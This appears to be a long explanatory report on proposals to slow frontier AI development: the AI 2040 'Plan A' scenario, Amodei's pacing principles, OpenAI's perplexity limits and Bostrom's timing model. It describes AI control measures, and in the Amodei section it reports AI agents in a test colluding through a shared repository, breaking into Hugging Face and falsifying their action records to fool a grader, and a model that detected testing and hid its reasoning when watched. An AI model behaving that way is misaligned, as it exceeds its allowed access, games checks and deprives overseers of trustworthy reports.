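| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Heavy investment in safety while capabilities rise slowly and under control |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead for American developers | 1–3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months, taken from its lead | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly "janky" handoff to AI systems |
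| D | A small team inside a company | No dedicated period | Whatever safety measures the team can manage with limited computing power |

A handoff is the point when people let AI systems take over most of the work, including making later systems safe. Researchers would have years to check whether the systems could be trusted with this work under Plan A, but under Plan C the company would have to hand it over after a few months, using methods it knew to be crude.

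Plan C is an example of burning a lead. Carlsmith points out that if every careful company races to gain a lead it can spend later, none may get much of one. A company could also drop out of the race and publish safety research for everyone else to use. It would then have more staff and chips for safety, but the companies still racing would be as dangerous as before.

Greenblatt also estimated the chance of AI takeover under each plan. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports his tentative figures as about 45% for Plan D, which is roughly the present situation, and about 7% for Plan A. He put the risk at 75% under Plan E, where there is even less will to act than under Plan D.

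These numbers are one researcher's guesses. Even if they are right, the ten years cannot account for the whole difference of 38 percentage points, because a world that carried out Plan A would also spend more on safety, protect its models better and face less pressure from competitors.

### Plan A, stage by stage

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that gives a detailed version of the most ambitious plan. Greenblatt is one of its six named authors. The project's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, described a rapid race to superintelligence, and Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

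The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explained the stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The American government in the scenario makes only good decisions, while every other government behaves as it plausibly would, which includes cheating when it would benefit.

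| Period | What happens | What ends the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020s | The United States and China agree on joint regulation, find each other's AI chips and move them to monitored data centres | Each country knows where nearly all the chips are and what they are doing |
| Early to mid-2030s | Companies train better models below a shared capability ceiling, which both countries raise in step | Models reach the level of the most brilliant people |
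| Mid-2030s to about 2040 | The ceiling stays where it is, and AI systems work on alignment and other problems | People are very certain that the systems are aligned |
| From about 2040 | Governments give aligned AI systems control over matters such as nuclear weapons | The systems judge that it is safe to build superintelligence |

After several alarming advances, the American president concludes that no country can slow down alone and proposes joint regulation to China. The Chinese government accepts because it has similar fears and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Other countries join later as observers with little power. In return for following the rules, they get access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

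The two governments start with the supply of new chips, which is easy to control because only a few companies can design them (such as Nvidia and Huawei) or manufacture them (such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China). Inspectors at the factories make sure that new chips go only to licensed customers.

To find the chips already in use, officials look for data centres with enormous power supplies and trace the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them. Both countries then move these chips to licensed sites, where the other country's inspectors install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet. Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations developing it, says it would take one or two years to get ready.

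Existing companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, continue to train models and sell access to them, but they must do so inside the monitored data centres and stay below the rising ceiling. The pause stops the uncontrolled cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can check them.

The result would hardly feel like a slowdown. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. By the mid-2030s, the economy is roughly doubling every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo. The American government supports everyone else with a payment that is tied to the supply of computing power and rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

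The pause begins in the mid-2030s, when both countries stop raising the ceiling. Millions or even billions of AI systems, each about as capable as the best human experts, then work on alignment and on other problems such as disease. Alexander speaks of tens of billions of researcher-years and says the work would take about ten years, but his dates leave only about five between the start of the pause and 2040. The ten years presumably include research done while the ceiling is still rising.

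Nobody would know at first whether these systems could be trusted, so the plan depends on control, precautions that work even if a model is trying to cause harm. The data centres would have such slow outside connections that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades. Guards would search people entering or leaving for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything the models did and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers would read the models' written reasoning, and create a few misaligned models under strict conditions to test whether they could escape.

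The early research aims only to make the systems trustworthy enough to do good alignment research, because a misaligned model might hide the flaws in its own proposals. If this works, later systems can attempt much more, perhaps building a new kind of AI that mathematicians can prove is safe.

In the scenario, governments around 2040 let aligned AI systems decide whether anyone may launch nuclear weapons or seize power by force. Elected politicians and the Chinese leadership continue to make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander says the quick timing is only to keep the story moving. He thinks that if the systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

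The AI Futures Project chose a pause of about a decade over a much longer stop for several reasons. Arms-control agreements do not last forever. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project might also reach superintelligence using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed, which the AI Futures Project calculates would take somewhat more than ten years. Meanwhile, cheaper chips and better algorithms would let more people train dangerous AI systems.

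These reasons support using the time quickly, but they don't show that alignment researchers could finish by 2040, and this is the least complete part of the plan. The AI Futures Project attached an alignment roadmap to the scenario, and *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* repeats the roadmap's opening warning that it is "a very rough draft". The roadmap also describes what a responsible company should do under Plan C, with months to spare instead of years. Zvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, recommended reading the scenario and admired its authors' forecasting record, but did not endorse carrying out the plan as written.

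### Showing secrets to a rival

Every time the two countries raised the ceiling, someone would have to judge whether the next models were safe enough. Inside one country, a regulator can do this because companies more or less trust it to keep their secrets. Carlsmith thinks rival states would find it very hard to set up anything similar, even if both sincerely wanted to.

Suppose the United States wants an international body to approve its next model. To judge the safety case, its staff would need to know how the developers train and test the model and what the safeguards are. Some of the staff would be Chinese, or might secretly work for China. American officials would have to assume that everything they handed over would reach the Chinese government.

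A leak from a safety inspection would also shorten the pause. If China was running a secret project on hidden chips, the leaked methods would speed it up by letting it do more with the same hardware.

Sharing safety research creates a smaller version of the same problem, because a safety method can reveal something about the model it protects. Carlsmith thinks this would be easier to manage. With a trustworthy judge, each developer could prove that its own model was safe without publishing all its safety research.

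Carlsmith discusses several ways around the difficulty but does not claim that any would work. AI systems might examine the secret material and report only whether the model had passed. Countries might find judges that both sides consider neutral. A coalition could also impose limits on its rivals without giving them a say. It would then not have to show them anything, but it would hold a dangerous amount of power.

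Plan A takes the remaining option, which is to give up the secrets. Under what the scenario calls "total research transparency", companies would publish their methods, so an inspector would have little to steal. Companies would also gain less from racing to discover a new method, because competitors could read about it.

This makes green-lighting much easier, but a secret project could use every published advance. The plan therefore relies heavily on the estimate that inspectors would find 98.5% of the chips. If they missed 5%, a hidden project could have more than three times as much computing power as that estimate implies. Carlsmith also expects the leading country to resist, since by publishing its methods it would lose any advantage it had in algorithms.

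### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often describe the AI race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If the race works like this, neither country will slow down without an enforceable agreement.

Carlsmith, who draws on earlier work by Grace, thinks the race may be closer to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but each can catch only a hare alone. Each hunter does best to help with the stag if he expects the other to help, and to chase hares if he expects the other to chase hares.

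He supports this with an example. Suppose your country has a 50% chance of causing human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, and your rival has a 60% chance if it gets there first. If both go slowly, the risk falls to 10%, and neither country dominates the world afterward.

Whether you should go slowly also depends on how much you would dislike a world led by your rival. The table adds illustrative values to Carlsmith's figures. A surviving world is worth 1 if your country leads it, 0.75 if leadership is shared and 0.5 if your rival leads it, while extinction is worth 0. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

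| | Your rival goes slowly | Your rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You go slowly** | 10% risk, then a shared world. Value: 0.675 | 60% risk, then your rival's world. Value: 0.20 |
| **You rush** | 50% risk, then your world. Value: 0.50 | 50% or 60% risk, depending on who is first. Value: 0.35 |

Going slowly is better for you if your rival also goes slowly (0.675 versus 0.50), but rushing is better if your rival rushes (0.35 versus 0.20). On these values, going slowly is the better choice if you think there is at least a 46% chance that your rival will too.

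Whether each country slows down can therefore depend on what it expects the other to do. If American officials keep saying that China is certain to cheat, Chinese officials have more reason to expect the United States to rush, and so more reason to rush themselves. Carlsmith argues that when one country credibly shows it is willing to slow down, the other becomes more likely to slow down too.

The conclusion depends on how bad a rival's victory would be. If a government thinks a world led by its rival would be worth no more than extinction, and values a shared world halfway between that and a world it leads itself, it should rush whatever the rival does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, this happens when the government values a rival-led world at less than about a ninth of a world it leads.

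The choice also depends on what the extra time achieves. With the values in the table, going slowly together beats rushing alone only if it brings the risk below about 33%. Governments that expected alignment research to make little progress during a pause would have no reason to choose one.

Carlsmith does not claim that real governments are playing a stag hunt. If one of them does not believe that AI could cause extinction, it might see no benefit in a joint slowdown and rush regardless. Even two governments that took the danger seriously might secretly continue research on algorithms, because neither could check that the other had stopped. They would then still be racing on algorithms despite an agreement on chips.

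The table also treats "going slowly" as a single option, though the two countries would have to agree on the terms. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the bargaining would fail over those terms. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, which he thinks are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. But Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a large American lead as containment.

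This is a serious objection to Plan A in particular. The AI Futures Project worked hard to make China's consent believable, but it assumed that the United States would choose wisely. *Additional research for Plan A* expresses particular uncertainty about how American domestic government would develop. A reader can therefore accept the scenario's account of chips and inspectors and still doubt that an American president would sign the deal.

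### If the agreement breaks down

The agreement might also collapse after the two countries sign it. By the mid-2030s, they would have built vast numbers of chips and filled their data centres with AI systems as capable as the best human researchers. If the agreement collapsed then, either country could immediately set those systems to work on building superintelligence. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, warns that the resulting race would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried Plan A.

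How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. Forethought gives the example of someone who thinks an ordinary race is 99% likely to kill everyone. For that person, a race a hundred times faster cannot make things much worse. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, because they expect a shortage of computing power to prevent sudden progress, has much more to lose, since a failed deal would cause the sudden progress they had not expected.

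The AI Futures Project proposes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", an arrangement that would destroy the computing power if the agreement failed, so that neither country could break the deal and keep the chips it needed to win the race. Carlsmith similarly suggests that countries could build approved data centres in places that are easy to attack. But he thinks a peace based on sabotage could be dangerously unstable, since a country might find a way to defend its data centres. It could then leave the agreement with its own chips intact and destroy its rival's.

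## Slowing without stopping, as AI companies propose

Plan A cannot begin until the American and Chinese governments reach a deal. The largest AI companies propose a kind of pacing that needs less agreement at the start. A company can adopt some of it alone, and Congress could impose most of the rest on every American developer. Throughout, companies would have to show that their safety work had kept up with their models' abilities.

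### Pledges that depend on rivals

AI companies have promised before to hold back under certain conditions. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to AGI first and to help that rival instead, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes.

Later pledges left more room for competition. In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them, according to 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that gives career advice. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It could still use up such a lead by pausing.

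The companies are afraid of losing customers, investors and researchers to rivals that don't slow down. 80,000 Hours expects companies that hold back to lose more ground as AI systems do more of the research. A company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but it might fall several months behind a rival whose AI systems did all the research.

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development, loosely modeled on missile treaties. It said the leading companies would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine. Lawfare quotes a similar pledge from a market-leading company, which said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

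In July, staff from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a letter about a slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted countries to coordinate in building tools that could verify a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Without such tools, companies that have each promised to slow down if the others do have no reason to go first.

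### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei did not always want to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. In his view, the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn an enormous amount from today's models, both about how to build AI well and about how it goes wrong, which is the argument about end time applied to the present.

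AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. This persuaded him, because he feared that the process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other was an incident in July. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. The AI agents taking the test began to communicate through a software repository they could all reach. Together they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they expected to find some of the answers. They then altered the records of their actions to fool the automated grader.

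The agents did little economic damage, but Amodei thought a more capable group with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, such a group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and he wanted every frontier company to behave as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own.

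In his view, "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. They would study current models, align and safeguard new ones before moving on, and let outsiders confirm that they had done so. The public would also have more time to decide how to use the technology. The July incident, in which agents trained by a leading company attacked targets nobody had given them, is good evidence that this work is necessary but weaker evidence that a year or two would be enough.

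### Three steps and five principles

The September plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take out of order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
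3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. It promised the evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*. The third step is meant to prevent companies in China and elsewhere from speeding up while American ones hold back.

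In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei turned to legislation. He still opposed stopping or pausing AI altogether because he believed that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are very large, and that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever stopped believing this could be done safely.

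His alternative continues what he calls the "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages. He admits that this works best for a leading company, and that staying ahead also speeds up the field.

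But example and recruitment are not enough at this stage, so he proposed five principles for a federal law. The table is based on UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) and NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026).

| Principle | What it would mean for companies |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | They assess the risks before training a model and before using it internally, as well as before selling it, and publicly report serious incidents |
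| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a regulator can block a release |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent experts work inside each company with access like an employee's |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | They wait before using a much more capable new model to improve later models |
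| Pacing the frontier | They may not train or deploy models above a certain level of capability until they have adequate safeguards |

For the last principle, Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, but he preferred capability thresholds set by a regulator. Thresholds would not weaken as algorithms became more efficient, and they would delay a company only until it had made its model safe.

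But a threshold depends on good tests. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, Astra, could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A model that crosses a threshold also already exists, so thieves could steal it or it might try to escape.

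Embedded evaluators could help here because they would see how a company trained a model as well as how the model behaved in tests. They would need the access that companies have promised. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who reviewed Plan A, supported most of the principles but wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given evaluators everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubted that regulators could write a risk-report requirement that would be hard for a reluctant company to game.

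### How a waiting period slows the cycle

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better successors, which then do the same. They cannot yet do this without people, but Amodei thinks they could "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Under his fourth principle, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. The regulator could extend the wait, and companies could still use the model for safety work. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

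Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each model with help from the previous one, so it finishes about three models a year. If work on the next model stopped completely during a 90-day wait, each cycle would take 210 days, and the company would finish fewer than two a year.

In practice, the company's staff and its older models would continue. If they worked half as fast as they would with the new model, they would do 45 days' worth of work during the 90-day wait and have 75 days' worth left. The cycle would take 165 days, so the wait would delay the next model by 45 days. A 60-day wait would delay it by 30. More generally, a wait of *W* days adds

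*W* × (1 − *r*)

days to the cycle, where *r* is the speed of work without the new model, as a fraction of the speed with it.

For now, a company barred from using its newest model would probably still work at more than half speed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and has evaluators at Anthropic, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Taking away all AI assistance would therefore roughly halve the company's speed. The proposed law would take away only the newest model, so at present a 90-day wait would probably delay the company by less than 45 days.

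The delay is longer if development is accelerating. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of the work. Without a wait, the company takes 120 days to build the first successor, then 60, 30 and 15 days to build the next three.

| | Cycle at a steady pace | When the fourth successor is ready if each model doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 120 days | Day 225 |
| 90-day wait, with staff and older models still at work | 165 days | Day 375 |
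| 90-day wait, with all work on the successor stopped | 210 days | Day 585 |

Without a wait, the cycles in this example shrink so fast that any number of further models would arrive before day 240. A wait always gives people 90 days to study a model before it starts to improve others. The doubling is arbitrary, but the benefit does not depend on that exact rate. A wait matters most in the situation Amodei fears, when AI systems do most of the work and each one is much faster than the last.

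At a steady pace, waiting achieves much less. If each wait added 45 days, a company would need about eight cycles, or more than three and a half years, to fall a year behind its original schedule. Amodei would also need the capability thresholds to get his extra year or two in time. Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of only 14 days, which would add about a week to the cycle in the example.

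Companies could also avoid the wait by improving their models in small steps, none of them significant enough to count, so the regulator would have to add the steps together. Because the rule covers what engineers do with a model inside the company, outsiders could hardly tell whether anyone was breaking it, and enforcement would depend on the embedded evaluators.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

To set a threshold for all companies, a regulator needs a measure of capability that works for all of them. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Companies first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then use other methods to bring out particular abilities. Pachocki argued that new abilities arise mainly from better prediction.

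A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. To measure perplexity, researchers take text that the model did not see in training and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If there are *N* tokens and these probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

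Lower values mean better predictions. A model that gave the right token a 50% chance every time would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. The table gives OpenAI's values, including the range Pachocki expects next, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The percentages follow from the formula if OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Models | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What the models could do |
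|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Reason usefully in writing, step by step |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | over 45% | Transform parts of cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Small improvements in prediction have come with very large changes in ability. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which value. After OpenAI upgraded a model at about 0.76, the model began solving long-standing mathematical problems one after another. He thinks AI systems could make a similar run of discoveries about pretraining "as soon as 2027", and that safety research probably won't speed up enough to match.

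Pachocki therefore proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes his condition that nobody cross a limit until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". One milestone might be a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable. After reaching the milestone, developers would agree on the next limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply.

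A rule based on perplexity alone would be hard to write. Companies test on different text and train on different data, so their scores are not directly comparable. OpenAI's figures come from its private code, so outsiders cannot check them. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, and near that score a tiny improvement might bring a large jump in ability.

The measure also doesn't capture anything that companies add after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same score, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The progress between them came almost entirely from this later training, especially in reasoning. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's score, they could still have made most of that progress. Zvi still found the measure useful, as did a METR employee writing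 in a personal capacity, who considered it much better than computing power alone because more efficient methods account for much of the recent acceleration.

On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, put the idea in more general terms in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI but wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises their argument that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control. Altman added that people might be unable to control AI systems far beyond their understanding.

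Altman and Brockman would raise the limit as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each threshold. For the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models. Altman and Brockman also said that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over the future.

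The companies disagree about who should decide. OpenAI would rely on standards agreed between developers, while Amodei wants a law. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. But the two plans could be combined. Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure, and a regulator could use it to help set the thresholds in his fifth principle.

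### Antitrust law and rivals that carry on

Any agreement between the companies may conflict with antitrust law, which forbids competitors to fix prices or agree to produce less. If the leading AI companies promised each other not to release better models for a year, the agreement would closely resemble those the law exists to prevent. A Lawfare article calls a coordinated pause the most acute form of this problem and argues that uncertainty about the law discourages even milder cooperation on safety. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what companies may do together. In September, Amodei suggested that the government might grant waivers.

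Antitrust campaigners distrust that request. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's appeal for an exemption "a ruse". According to ynet, Altman wrote in September that companies should act without waiting for a new law or an antitrust exemption, although they would need Washington's help to coordinate with other countries.

The difficulty affects some proposals more than others. Congress could impose a 90-day wait on each company separately, so the companies would not have to agree with each other. Altman's view is convincing for steps a company takes alone, such as admitting evaluators, but less convincing for OpenAI's common limits, which depend on competitors promising each other not to build something.

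Pacing by law would also deal with American rivals that refuse to slow down. OpenAI complained in November that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed similar standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". Amodei compares AI with aviation and medicines, where most companies may behave responsibly but one that doesn't can endanger the public.

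Foreign rivals are harder to restrain than domestic ones. The November essay combines domestic rules with chip export controls meant to keep China from catching up while American companies wait. Zvi agreed that the United States had time to take reasonable precautions, and thought its advantage over China was larger than Amodei suggested.

### Who benefits from a slower pace

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published the first essay. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, eleven days before he published the second. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it. The company was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Even if Amodei was sincere, Karpf did not want the head of that company to decide how fast everyone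 should go.

The American Conservative went further and accused Amodei of creating a cartel. Large companies can afford audits and risk reports whose cost might ruin a new competitor, and developers who give their models away could suffer too. The magazine also questioned the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for evaluations.

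One reply, from Alberto's newsletter, is that Amodei was asking for safety regulation long before he had any power to obtain it. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by UA.News, thinks that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas this debate is public and involves an industry that most people distrust. Investors also did not seem to think a slowdown would make them richer. Shares in SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 13.2% when Altman and others backed the first essay.

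A company that is ahead can sincerely fear an accident and also profit from rules that keep others behind. These mixed motives are most concerning when a company checks its own promises or helps write a law. In October, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. One of Anthropic's top lobbyists then promised to revise the draft, including the section on whether federal rules would override state laws. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits.

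David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI, wrote that if the companies really wanted to slow down, they should do so without asking permission, ynet reported. He thought their demand for a coordination framework could look like an attempt to extort the public and the political system.

Anthropic has partly met the challenge by unilaterally delaying its next training run. But it also released two new frontier models in November, and both it and OpenAI say they mean to moderate their work rather than stop it, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Sacks's argument works against companies that refuse to act until the law changes, but it doesn't show that they could achieve enough alone, since less careful rivals could still overtake them.

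### Reactions in Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected the idea within days of the September essay. He said that the United States was ahead of China, that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the scenarios in the warnings would not happen. Later that month, his administration adopted some of what Amodei had asked for. It reached a voluntary accord with leading AI companies and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei described the accord as advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators. Neither measure limits how quickly companies may improve their models.

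The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan a Cold War tactic meant to hold back China's technology, preserve American dominance and exclude China from writing the world's rules for AI. The plan gives that reading some support, because Amodei wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips. The response also fits Friedman's warning that Beijing would see such terms as containment. However, *Global Times* does not negotiate for the Chinese government, which did agree to the hotline.

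### Whether a universal pause would be good

Other critics say Amodei asks for too little. Representative Casar responded to the second essay by again calling for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported.

Zvi complained that Amodei had left his view unclear. The fear that authoritarian states will build AI first is a reason not to pause alone, but it doesn't count against a pause that includes China and everyone else who matters. Scott Alexander had asked people in Amodei's position to say whether they would support an indefinite pause if all relevant parties joined. Zvi wanted Amodei to answer, and suspected that he would say no.

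The answer would show what could change his mind. If Amodei would welcome a universal pause, he disagrees with MIRI mainly about whether governments can arrange and enforce one, and a workable treaty should persuade him. If he would oppose it even then, he must think that the benefits of continuing outweigh the remaining danger. That judgement depends on his belief that companies can build powerful AI safely. Zvi found no explanation for this belief in the essay, and did not see why Anthropic could be sure of noticing in time if the belief was wrong.

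## The case that delay does more harm than good

The case against even a universal pause depends on what people lose by waiting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many readers that AI could wipe out humanity, tries to calculate that loss in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He starts from the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most diseases and reverse ageing, so anyone who dies during a delay loses the chance of a much longer life.

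He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the disease will do so eventually. Waiting for a better surgeon can be sensible, as long as the patient is likely to survive until then.

### What people alive today stand to gain

Bostrom first considers only two choices, building superintelligence now or never building it. He makes four assumptions:

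- Without superintelligence, people alive today have 40 years left on average.
- If it goes well, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.
- If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately.
- Only people who already exist count.

If superintelligence has a chance *x* of going badly, building it gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years, compared with 40 if nobody builds it. Building it therefore increases life expectancy as long as *x* is below about 97%.

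The threshold is high mainly because the calculation assumes that success would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years. If success raised it only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. Even 33% is far above the 10% that Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable.

People care about more than how long they live on average. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He therefore adds risk aversion and a preference for sooner benefits to later versions of the model. The biggest change is that he also lets people wait while safety research makes superintelligence less dangerous.

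### When to stop waiting

To benefit from superintelligence, a person has to live until someone builds it and then survive the result. Let *R* be the risk of catastrophe from building it now. Let *b* be the background risk, here the yearly chance of dying from something that superintelligence would have prevented. After a wait of *t* years, the person's chance of benefiting is

*e*⁻ᵇᵗ × (1 − *R*)

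Another year of waiting helps by however much *R* falls. It also costs about *b* × (1 − *R*), because the person may die before a launch that would have succeeded. Delay therefore pays as long as

yearly fall in *R* > *b* × (1 − *R*)

As an illustration, suppose that *R* is 20% and falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year, which is about two percentage points in the first year. Bostrom sets the background risk at 2.5% a year, so waiting costs 2.5% × 0.8, or two percentage points. The gain and the cost are equal, and there is no reason to delay. (Bostrom's full formula gives about four months, because it allows for the small risk of death that remains after a success.)

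If *R* keeps falling at a constant rate *r*, the right time to build is when *R* has dropped to *b* / (*b* + *r*). The table shows how long that takes from a starting risk of 20%. Of the background risks, only the 2.5% is Bostrom's, and the two lower ones are Carlsmith's estimates.

| How fast *R* falls | *b* = 2.5% a year | *b* = 0.75% a year | *b* = 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | No delay | No delay | About 79 years |
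| 10% a year | No delay | About 10 years | About 30 years |
| 50% a year | About 3 years | About 5 years | About 9 years |

A high starting risk doesn't necessarily justify a long delay. Suppose that building superintelligence today would be 99% likely to kill everyone, but researchers could halve the risk every year. Given the background risk Bostrom assumes, people should wait just under five years, when the risk would be about 3.5%. If the risk fell by only 10% a year, they should wait 16 years.

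If safety research achieves almost nothing, Bostrom's model favours building at once, even at very high risk. A 5% chance of living 1,400 years averages 70 years, more than the 40 years people have left now.

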